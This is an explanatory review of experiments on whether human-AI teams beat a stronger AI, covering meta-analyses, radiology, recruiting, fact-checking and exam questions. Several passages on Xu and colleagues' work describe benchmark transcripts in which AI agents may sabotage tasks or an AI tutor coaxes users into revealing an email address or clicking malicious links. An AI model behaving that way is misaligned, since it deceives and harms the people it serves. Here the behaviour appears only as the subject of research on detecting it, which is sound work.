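A joint track record might show that the person does better on some types of case. Donahue and colleagues derive how much better she has to be. Let a be the AI's average error, h the person's, and w the average weight that the team gives her. Their condition for complementarity comes from the equation

team's average error = a + w(h − a) − C,

where C is the covariance between her weight on a type of case and her advantage there (the AI's error minus hers). The term w(h − a) is the same loss that random choice produces. C is the amount the team wins back by listening to her more where she is better. A team with a stronger AI beats it exactly when C is larger than w(h − a).

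In their invented clinic, the doctors' average weight is 0.5, so w(h − a) is 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.125. C is 0.1 in the version where the team loses to the algorithm and 0.175 in the version where it wins. They also describe a clinic that gives the doctors 90% of the weight on the patients they grade worse than the algorithm and 10% on those they grade better. In that clinic, C is −0.16 and the team is off by 0.79, which is worse than the doctors or the algorithm alone.

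Donahue and colleagues assume that the team's error on each type of case lies between its members' errors. Under this assumption, if the weight is the same for every type, C is zero and the team can't win. A constant weight helped in the temperature example because errors could cancel, which the assumption rules out.

The person and the AI don't need opposite strengths. In another of their examples, the doctors are off by 1.48 grades on one type of patient and 0.02 on the other, while the algorithm is off by 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on the first type, yet the team is off by only 0.45 on average. But under their assumptions, a team that beats both its members always does worse than the unaided person on at least one type of case. In the winning clinic, the error on one type of patient rises from 0.35 for the doctor alone to 0.46 for the team.

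Steyvers and colleagues use a track record differently, to learn how to combine a person's confidence with an AI's. They collected about 29,000 classifications from 145 people, who sorted 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories, and ran five image-recognition networks on the same photographs. In their model, the person and the AI each have an internal score for every category. The right category scores higher on average, by an amount that measures ability. The scores also contain random noise, which can be correlated between the person and the AI. The model estimates the abilities and the correlation from photographs with known labels, then combines the person's stated confidence with the network's probabilities.

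Confidence helped a great deal on the most distorted photographs. Pairs of one person and one network were right 74.8% of the time when the model combining their judgments used both parties' confidence and corrected for each one's typical mistakes, compared with 63.6% when it had only their chosen categories. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the model had learned how the two parties' judgments go together. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models.

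The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, and about 0.7 between two people or two networks. Steyvers and colleagues therefore counted a person and an AI as complementary only if together they beat both a pair of AIs and a pair of people. They found that this happens only when the person and the AI are fairly close in accuracy.

Their formula for a pair's accuracy also gives the weaker condition for improving on one AI. The person's answer deserves some positive weight when her ability, as a fraction of the AI's, is greater than the correlation between them. For yes-or-no questions, with the correlations they use in their theoretical predictions (0.33 between a person and an AI, 0.71 between two AIs), the formula gives these thresholds:

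| AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy needed to improve on the AI | Person's accuracy needed to add more than a second AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 82% |
| 98% | 75% | 93% |

These thresholds assume an ideal combiner who knows the abilities and the correlation. A single weaker person can overturn the AI here on questions where she is confident and the AI is not. She never could under the log-odds rule for voting, because each voter had the same weight on every question. Adding someone who is right 70% of the time would improve on the AI with 90% accuracy alone, although adding a second AI would help more. The same person would add nothing to the AI with 98% accuracy unless her errors were less correlated with the AI's than they were on these photographs.

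## What do experiments find when people work with a better AI, and why?

People who work with a better AI usually score higher than they would alone but lower than the AI would alone. The main evidence comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments with 370 separate results.

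Some experiments measured accuracy, and others measured error size or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower than the baseline it was compared with.

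| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

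Participants chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, so their true average could easily be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

The same gap in accuracy can produce different values of g, because the spread of scores depends partly on the length of the test. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the team scores 5 points below the AI. Then g is about −0.61 on a 500-question test, where luck adds little to the spread of scores, and about −0.35 on a 15-question test, where luck adds much more. Some experiments used as few as 15 images and others as many as 500, so the averages in the table are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

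### When the AI is the stronger member

The mixing argument is about the experiments in which the AI was stronger. There, the average team fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI and beat people working alone by 0.74. Adding these together puts the AI about 1.28 standard deviations above the people, with the team a bit more than halfway up. A team that used the person's answer on a random 42% of the questions would end up in the same place. (This is only a rough estimate, since the two averages needn't use the same standard deviation.)

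In the experiments where people were stronger than the AI, the teams beat people working alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average. This result is harder to reconcile with the mixing argument. If adding a weaker source always lowered the score, these teams would have done worse than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a simple average of the two members could never beat the stronger one.

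In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. So the person usually had the final say even when the AI was better at the task. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 90%. People alone therefore got 19 of every 100 photographs wrong. If the participants always chose either their own answer or the AI's, the AI must have been right on at least 9 of those 19. The participants evidently recognised many of those cases.

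On fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. A team would also score 69% by using the person's answer on a random 22% of the reviews and the AI's on the rest. On a yes-or-no question, 55% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so participants had few genuine corrections to offer, however well they judged when to offer them. The comparison therefore fits the explanation by Vaccaro and colleagues, but it doesn't separate the effect of knowing when to intervene from the effect of knowing the answer.

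Putting the stronger member in charge doesn't guarantee a gain, either. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams assessed whether social science research could be reproduced. People with AI help did better than teams led by the AI, but no better than people working without AI.

### Older systems and newer ones

The results behind these averages vary a great deal. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in how teams compared with their better member came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Many individual teams could therefore have beaten a stronger AI even though the average was −0.54. That average supports the claim that teams often score lower than the AI, but not that they must.

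Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the experiments mostly predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers, so the effect sizes may not apply to current systems. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks. Participants typically classified images or texts after seeing a suggested label, which isn't much like working through a proof with a system that can explain and revise its steps.

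Two further reasons for caution probably matter less. Journals may prefer certain results, but Vaccaro and colleagues expect any such preference to favour successful teams, which would make the true average even lower. The choice of baseline slightly biases the results against teams. When a person and an AI are nearly equal, the one with the higher measured score is more likely to have been lucky, so comparing the team with that score makes the team look a little worse than it is.

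Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, such as language models and image generators. For *AutoAnalysis*, they built a system of AI agents that searches for new experiments, decides which ones qualify and extracts the numbers. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

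Newer AI therefore hasn't removed the pattern, at least in the published experiments. But only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so most research on working with generative AI can't test the mixing argument. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. The agents included only peer-reviewed papers. Peer review takes time, so many of the models tested are probably well behind current ones.

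The agents may also have made mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different developer check another 30. The second model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. They describe this as a sanity check and want larger, independent checks.

The new data also suggest a reason for the difference between decision and creation tasks. The AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks but was only about as good as people on creation tasks. If the same was true of the older experiments, teams may have done worse on decision tasks partly because the AI was more often the stronger member in those tasks, and the type of task would matter less than it seems to.

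### Few participants found out whether they were right

A person can learn when an AI is unreliable only if she finds out which of its answers were wrong, and most experiments didn't give participants this information. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and records what participants had a chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the correct answers during the task, and none compared groups with and without feedback.

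Berger and colleagues could therefore only compare studies that gave feedback with studies that didn't. Without feedback, the average team performed 0.17 standard deviations worse than its better member, and with feedback it performed 0.12 better. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is weak.

Feedback made a larger difference in studies where the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, teams fell 0.31 short (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, they were 0.30 ahead (−0.18 to 0.48). In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the truth. This seems plausible, since a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can be just as convincing as an explanation of a right one, and people can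 learn which features of an explanation go with errors only from feedback.

The figure of 0.30 doesn't show that feedback lets people beat a stronger AI. It is an average of only 24 results, and the interval around it includes zero. Studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in many ways, although the effect kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor in the original meta-analysis, one at a time. The figure also compares teams with their better member, human or AI, so part of the gain may come from experiments in which people were stronger.

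Berger and colleagues could look for learning directly in the three studies that had data on individual questions. Participants gradually aligned with a better AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. This learning closes the gap between the team and the AI, but a person who always agrees with the AI can only tie with it. To beat the AI, she also has to learn where it is wrong, which takes longer when it makes few mistakes. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes about three errors in a session of 30 questions.

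### Overreliance and reduced effort

Overreliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) can't by itself explain why teams score below a stronger AI, though it is probably the best-known way people misuse AI advice. A person who accepts every answer from the AI overrelies as much as possible, and her team gets the same score as the AI.

In the earlier example, the AI scores 90 and the person can correct 4 of its errors, so overreliance can make the team miss out on at most 4 points. The team can score below 90 only by overriding correct answers. Therefore, if the average team scores well below a stronger AI, its members must be rejecting or altering a lot of correct advice.

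Overreliance can still cancel out the gains from a better AI. According to Amin and colleagues' summary, Bansal and colleagues found that updating an AI to make it more accurate can lower the team's score because people come to rely on it too much. Explanations didn't seem to prevent this and sometimes made it worse. Berger and colleagues also found poor results for explanations without feedback.

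People may also rely on a better AI because checking it takes effort. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so every applicant had an objective score, and asked the recruiters to judge only mathematical ability. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and the recruiters knew which kind they had.

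Recruiters with better AI were less accurate than recruiters with weaker AI. Those with the weaker AI spent more time on each application, were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically, and got better at working with it over time. (Some accounts go further. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick in which the recruiters with high-quality AI also did worse than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's abstract makes only the comparison with weaker AI.)

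Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model. A recruiter can either follow the AI or make the effort to examine the application, in which case she is always right. If she is willing to give up as much as 10 percentage points of accuracy to avoid that effort, she examines an application only when the AI is less than 90% sure. With an AI that is 80% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time, she examines every application and the team is always right. With an AI that is 92% sure and right 92% of the time, she examines none, so the team's accuracy falls 8 points to 92% even though the AI's has risen 12 points.

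In this model the team never scores below the AI, because the recruiter either copies the AI's answer or replaces it with a correct one. Reduced effort can therefore explain why a team does worse with a better AI, but not why a team does worse than its AI alone. That may happen because a person who has stopped paying attention still overrides the AI occasionally, and does so badly.

Experienced recruiters were the main source of the experiment's overall result, because they were better at improving on a weak AI's recommendations. But they did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. With a perfect AI, every disagreement is a mistake, so their habit of thinking for themselves could only lower their scores. A habit that helps someone work with one AI can therefore hurt her work with its successor, unless she notices how much the AI has improved.

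### Discounting the AI and counting evidence twice

Radiologists are a good test of how experts handle advice from a better AI, because they often know things about the patient that the AI doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The AI had been trained on 224,316 X-rays and received only the image. The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray only, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. Some saw the same patient under several conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier reading.

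The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy. Showing them the clinical history did. So they had useful information that the AI lacked, which is what a team needs to beat a stronger AI, and they still failed to benefit from combining the two. (Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because no definitive test exists for most of these conditions. The same problem would make it hard to give working radiologists reliable feedback.)

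Their stated probabilities moved towards the AI's predictions, so they didn't ignore it. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The AI's help also made their diagnoses better when they had been unsure themselves and worse when they had been confident.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two separate mistakes, which they describe with an equation for how a person updates her beliefs:

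log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output would be if the patient had the disease than if the patient didn't. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and her own view (d = 1), and she works out the strength of the AI's evidence given what she has already seen. The first mistake is giving the AI too little weight relative to one's own view, so that b is smaller than d. The second is treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own, when both come partly from the same X-ray.

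For example, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow that raises the odds to 3 to 1, so she puts the probability at 75%. The AI detects the same shadow and a second feature that she missed, which halves the odds to 1.5 to 1, so it reports 60%. Since the AI's estimate is based on all her evidence and more, she should lower hers to 60% too.

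| How she uses the AI's report of 60% | Her final probability |
|---|---|
| Ideally | 60% |
| Gives it half the proper weight | 68% |
| Treats it as independent evidence | 82% |
| Makes both mistakes | 79% |

If she only discounts the AI, she moves in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this mistake alone never makes the AI's help harmful. She does better than she would without the AI, although she may well do worse than the AI on its own.

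If she treats the AI's report as independent, she adjusts her estimate in the wrong direction. She takes 60% as a second opinion in favour of the disease, but the AI saw the same shadow and was less convinced by it. Giving the report less weight reduces the harm slightly but doesn't make the report helpful. This is also why an uncertain AI could be the harmful kind. Its 60% would be weak support for the disease if it were independent, but it should lower her confidence when it rests on evidence she has already counted.

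In the model that best fits the radiologists' behavior, they make both mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most patients would be best diagnosed by either the AI alone or an unaided radiologist, depending on the AI's prediction. Few should go to a radiologist who can see that prediction. A hospital that divided its patients this way would still use a human-AI team, but its radiologists would rarely have to combine the AI's opinion with their own.

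The second mistake is correlation neglect, as in Amin and colleagues' model of shared clues, and it can produce the overall pattern in the experiments. In the earlier example, where the AI has 60 clues and the person has 20, she always improves on her own estimate but does worse than the AI once it has about two thirds of her clues.

Amin and colleagues also prove a more general result, for squared error and some similar measures. The benefit a person gets from AI advice equals the value of what the AI knows beyond her, minus a penalty for how far her answers depart from the ideal combination. The same algebra works when the team is compared with the AI:

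AI's error − team's error = value of what the person knows beyond the AI − misuse penalty.

A team beats a stronger AI exactly when the person's knowledge adds more than her misuse of the AI's estimate takes away. If the AI already has 15 of the person's 20 clues, her knowledge adds the equivalent of 1.5 clues to the AI's 60, but her misuse takes away 3.3, so the team does worse than the AI alone.

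### Noise and systematic misuse

People's answers can depart from the ideal randomly, as when someone reads the same X-ray twice and gives two different probabilities, or systematically, as when someone gives the AI half the weight it deserves on every patient. The experiments suggest that a good part of the loss is systematic, whereas Harris predicted that people would just be adding noise.

With squared error, the misuse penalty divides exactly into these two parts. Suppose many radiologists judge the patient in the last example, where the ideal answer is 60%. Because they all make both mistakes, their answers average 79%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The penalty is 19² + 10² = 461 squared percentage points, of which 361 comes from the shared mistakes and 100 from noise.

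The two parts of the error need different remedies. If the scatter is independent, averaging the answers of ten radiologists reduces the noise from 100 to 10, but it leaves the shared error of 361 unchanged because they all lean the same way. Teaching them how much of the AI's evidence they have already seen could remove the shared error but leave the noise. A formula with good weights avoids both problems when combining judgments that people made without seeing the AI's answer.

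An average score doesn't show whether a team's errors are random or systematic. On hotel reviews, people working with the AI scored four points lower than the AI alone. They could have overridden it at random or consistently trusted certain misleading phrases. The radiologist study is more informative because it measured what radiologists believed with and without the AI. A model in which radiologists make only two systematic mistakes reproduced when AI help raised their accuracy and when it lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that many more patients would be best diagnosed by a radiologist with AI help if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

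It is less clear how to teach this. Before they could start, the radiologists in the study read how the AI worked and how it compared with radiologists, looked at fifty example X-rays with its output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. The radiologists still made the mistakes, so general information about an AI's accuracy is probably not enough.

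Feedback on individual cases may work better, as the comparison by Berger and colleagues suggests, and the recruiters with weaker AI did improve with practice. The design of the AI can also help. Amin and colleagues propose interfaces that separate what is new in the AI's advice from what the person already knows, and AI systems trained to predict what people miss. Other researchers have tried to reduce overreliance by making people think about a case before they accept a recommendation. This might help people catch more AI errors, but it could also encourage them to override correct answers, which does more harm when the AI is much better than they are.

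Even perfect use of the AI's advice has a limited benefit. In the example with 15 shared clues, training that removed the whole misuse penalty would raise the team from 58.2 clues to 61.5, so it would narrowly beat the AI instead of losing to it. If the person knows nothing that the AI doesn't, the same training would only let the team tie the AI.

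## Do teams beat AI alone on hard reasoning questions?

Teams of lay people and a language model have scored about the same as the model alone on hard exam questions. In fact-checking, a similar kind of team has beaten an AI that was more accurate than the people overall, because the people did better on the cases where the AI's confidence was lowest.

### A gain of four questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put 1,886 questions to OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini and to 420 online workers. They used graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a search engine (GPQA Diamond), expert-level academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam), logic and language puzzles (BIG-Bench), comprehension questions about long texts (QuALITY) and questions that require looking up and combining facts (FACTS Search). In three more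 sets, Hidden Agenda, SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies, the task was to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues dropped a ninth set, SimpleQA, from the team comparison because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of it right, which left a team almost nothing to improve.

GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's answer. The human answer was the most common one among up to three participants. Both sides also stated their confidence, which routing rules used to decide whose answer the team would submit for each question. Xu and colleagues tuned these rules on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952. On the test questions, the AI alone got 68.9% right, people alone got 49.9%, and the best team got 69.3%.

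The table converts the percentages for each source into numbers of questions.

| Source | Questions | AI right | People right | Only AI right | Only people right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 88 | 60 | 39 | 30 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 17 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| BIG-Bench | 232 | 143 | 69 | 90 | 16 |
| QuALITY | 180 | 145 | 110 | 51 | 16 |
| FACTS Search | 180 | 156 | 125 | 42 | 11 |
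| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 49 | 50 | 6 | 7 |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 37 | 27 | 24 | 14 |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 49 | 44 | 12 | 7 |
| All | 952 | 656 | 475 | 266 | 85 |

People alone were right on 85 of the 296 questions that the AI got wrong (8.9% of all questions), so the oracle ceiling is 77.8%. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have been right on about 148 of the 296. The break-even ratio is 266/85, or about 3.1.

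The best team seems to have easily exceeded that threshold. According to Xu and colleagues, the routing rule used the people's answer on 9 of the 85 correctable errors. The team answered four more questions correctly than the AI alone, which implies that the rule also replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong ones. It therefore overrode correctable errors at more than five times the rate at which it overrode correct answers, but it left the other 76 correctable errors in place.

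A gain of four questions out of 952 could easily be luck. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain this small. A test at the usual 5% significance level finds an effect 5% of the time even when there is none, so the study could hardly distinguish a real gain of this size from no gain.

The result doesn't fit a simple version of the mixing argument either. People received between 1% and 7% of the questions, depending on the arrangement. Sending that many to people at random would have lowered the team's score by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, a loss that routing by confidence at least avoided.

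Two features of the study make the human scores hard to interpret. First, participants could use the web and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively, so "people alone" may include some AI help, which would also increase the error overlap. Second, the correct answer to every GPQA question was Option 1. Participants chose Option 1 on 38% of GPQA questions, compared with 21% on the other multiple-choice questions. The higher rate on GPQA may only mean that they did better than guessing, not that they were biased towards the first option.

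### Low confidence mostly marks questions that nobody can answer

A routing rule based on the AI's confidence works only if the AI is less sure on the questions where people can correct it. Xu and colleagues sorted the 952 questions by who got them right and found these averages:

| Who was right | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|
| Both | 81% |
| Only the AI | 77% |
| Only people | 65% |
| Neither | 52% |

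The AI was least confident on the questions that people couldn't answer either. So when a rule hands people the questions the AI is least confident about, it usually doesn't matter whose answer the team uses. Even the best confidence threshold, chosen using the test results, would have raised the team's score only to 69.5%.

The AI's confidence was even less useful on the deception transcripts, where its right answers were no more likely than its wrong ones to come with high confidence. But people could have helped more there than elsewhere, since the three deception sets make up about a fifth of the questions but a third of the 85 that only people got right. On SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent may be sabotaging a task, the AI scored 57.8% and the oracle ceiling was 79.7%.

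The type of question might be a better guide. On Hidden Agenda, people caught an AI tutor coaxing someone into revealing a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links that people missed. On FACTS Search, every question that only people got right needed a single lookup, and the AI did better on questions that required chaining several facts together. Xu and colleagues noticed these patterns after the fact, and each involves only a few questions.

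Some of the same researchers later tried to use such patterns in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They had a language model read each new question and predict whether a person was likely to do better than the AI. This recovered more human corrections than a rule based on how consistent the AI's answers were, but it also overrode more of the AI's correct answers.

### Showing people the AI's top two answers

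Xu and colleagues also tried helping people on the questions where the AI was least confident. New participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer. The 122 test questions came from all eight sources. The scores here are for individual participants, not for the most common answer among three people.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
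|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |

With the suggestions, people's accuracy rose from nine points below the AI's to slightly above it. But most of the improvement came from agreeing with the AI more often when it was right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant.

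On average, the assisted participants correctly answered about 19 of the 76 questions the AI got wrong, but missed about 18 of the 46 it got right. They scored less than one question higher than the AI, so this result can't establish that the team was better.

Xu and colleagues see overreliance here, since participants adopted one of the AI's two suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong. In those cases, they were right 22% of the time when they adopted a suggestion and 29% of the time when they rejected both. Adopting a suggestion could still lead to a right answer because one of the two was sometimes correct. Participants also did no worse on questions the AI got wrong than they had without help. The suggestions may have misled them on some questions and helped them on others. For example, participants made good use of suggestions that pointed them to the relevant part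 of a long text, because they could then check it themselves.

### Splitting questions into subtasks

In subtask delegation, people have to answer only the subtasks that the AI is unsure of. GPT-5-mini divided each of the same 122 questions into an average of about nine subtasks, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. Participants had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of them, and could comment on the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer.

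The results varied greatly between sources. The table gives the number of right answers, using the most common answer among the participants:

| Source | Questions | AI alone | People alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
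| Deception (three sets) | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 46 | 43 | 36 |

The gain of 18 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam comes from two questions, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about the permeability of textiles. The subtasks for both gave people something specific to look up. The loss of 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, compared with people alone, comes from five questions. Most of the GPQA questions required participants to satisfy several expert-level constraints at once, such as interpreting a spectrum while working out a molecule's symmetry. On some, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask itself with at least 90% confidence and still reached the wrong answer. Participants didn't have to answer anything on those questions, so they had little opportunity to notice the error.

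On deception, the method got all 17 questions wrong. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would get about half right, so the problem probably wasn't that people judged the transcripts badly. Xu and colleagues read the subtasks and found that many had nothing to do with deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get someone to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

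Delegation had a small lead only when the deception questions, where it did worst, were excluded. It then got 36 of 105 right, compared with 34 for people alone and 32 for the AI alone.

The human contribution is also hard to isolate, because the study compared delegation with GPT-5-mini's ordinary answers, not with GPT-5-mini working through the same subtasks alone. On QuALITY, people received only 0.5% of the subtasks, so the improvement over people alone was almost entirely the AI's work, and the team's score only equalled the AI's own. The best evidence that people helped comes from FACTS Search, where they received nearly half of the subtasks and the team got 11 questions right, compared with 6 for the AI alone.

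### A fact-checking team that won

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a statistically significant gain over a stronger AI. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The AI fact-checker broke each of 1,918 sentences into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

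The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual participants, who could research the sentences online, were right on 75.1%, and the most common verdict among five or six of them was right on 80.6%. The team used the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 62% and the people's verdict otherwise. The team was right on 89.3%, about 30 more sentences than the AI alone.

The gain came from the 280 sentences that the rule sent to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of those, and people on 71.3%. In the study by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, the AI was still slightly more accurate than people on the 122 questions where it was least confident (37.7% against 35.2% for the most common human answer), so handing all of those to people would have lowered the team's score. A weaker person can therefore help a stronger AI through this kind of rule if her accuracy falls less than the AI's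 on the questions where the AI is unsure.

Fact-checking may suit lay people better than exam questions do. Someone who has never heard of a historical event can often find a page that confirms or contradicts a sentence about it, but a search is less likely to help them with an organic chemistry problem.

The true gain may be smaller than 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on the same 1,918 sentences, although the team also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds below 74%, so the result doesn't depend on that exact choice. In addition, the reference answers came from careful human raters. If those raters tended to make the same mistakes as the participants, the scoring would have favoured people over the AI.

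Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. Showing participants the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from about 69% to 73%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict produced no clear gain, because it helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. With the quotations alone, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right and did not fall when it was wrong.

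In a further run with the search results and quotations, the team reached 91.3%. But people from the earlier experiments could take part in this run, so some of the extra two points may have come from practice. Results from a later wave make this more likely. Unassisted participants in that wave were individually right on 82.7% of all the sentences, and the team whose human members had no AI help reached 90.3%. The quotations no longer improved participants' accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing participants everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced it.

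### When the person has to ask the AI

In these experiments, the AI received each question exactly as the researchers wrote it. Someone using a chatbot has to word the question herself, and leaving something out can lower the team's score.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured the combined effect of this and people's own judgment. It used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models. Participants answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They could write to the chatbot however they liked and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

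On mathematics, people working with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. The older experiments showed the same pattern of augmentation without complementarity. With Llama-3.1-8b, the team did about as well as the model alone. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to people hurting the team by making the questions more ambiguous than the original text, but helping it by sometimes recognising mistakes in the model's reasoning. The weaker model made more mistakes, so people had more chances to help.

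Using a stronger model raised team scores much less than it raised the AI's score alone. GPT-4o outscored Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points when each answered alone. For teams, the gap was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 points when they had to attempt the question themselves first. A large improvement in the AI can therefore improve the team only slightly, making the AI alone more likely to overtake the team.

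The result also depends on how researchers test the AI alone. Standard tests often require a model to reply with a single letter, which prevents it from working through a calculation. Chang and colleagues instead gave it the full question and let it answer freely. Averaged over models and subjects, the single-letter scores differed from the team's scores by 21 points, and the free-answer scores by 10. A team could easily beat a model that has to answer with one letter and still lose to the same model when it can show its working, so only the free-answer comparison is a fair test of the mixing argument.

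### Newer models, same difficulty

The follow-up to the study by Xu and colleagues, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used answers from 416 lay participants in July and August 2026. The participants judged 3,957 items, including reasoning puzzles, factual questions and transcripts of possibly deceptive AI systems. The AI was either a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic or a Gemini model from Google.

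People did much better relative to the AI this time. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so the break-even ratio was 1.2 and the oracle ceiling was 78.0%.

The near tie applies to tasks that are still difficult for AI, not to hard tasks in general, because the researchers kept only datasets where a screening model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a dataset because models already did too well on it, as with a test of finding hidden flaws in computer code, where the model scored 95.8%. The near tie therefore doesn't mean that people were catching up with AI.

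Yet even with such a low break-even ratio, the teams gained nothing on average. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of assistance. For each one they picked the routing rule that turned out best on the test items, which should flatter the teams. The average team still scored 0.3 points below the better of its two members. (On some datasets that was the people, so the average shortfall against the AI alone would be smaller.)

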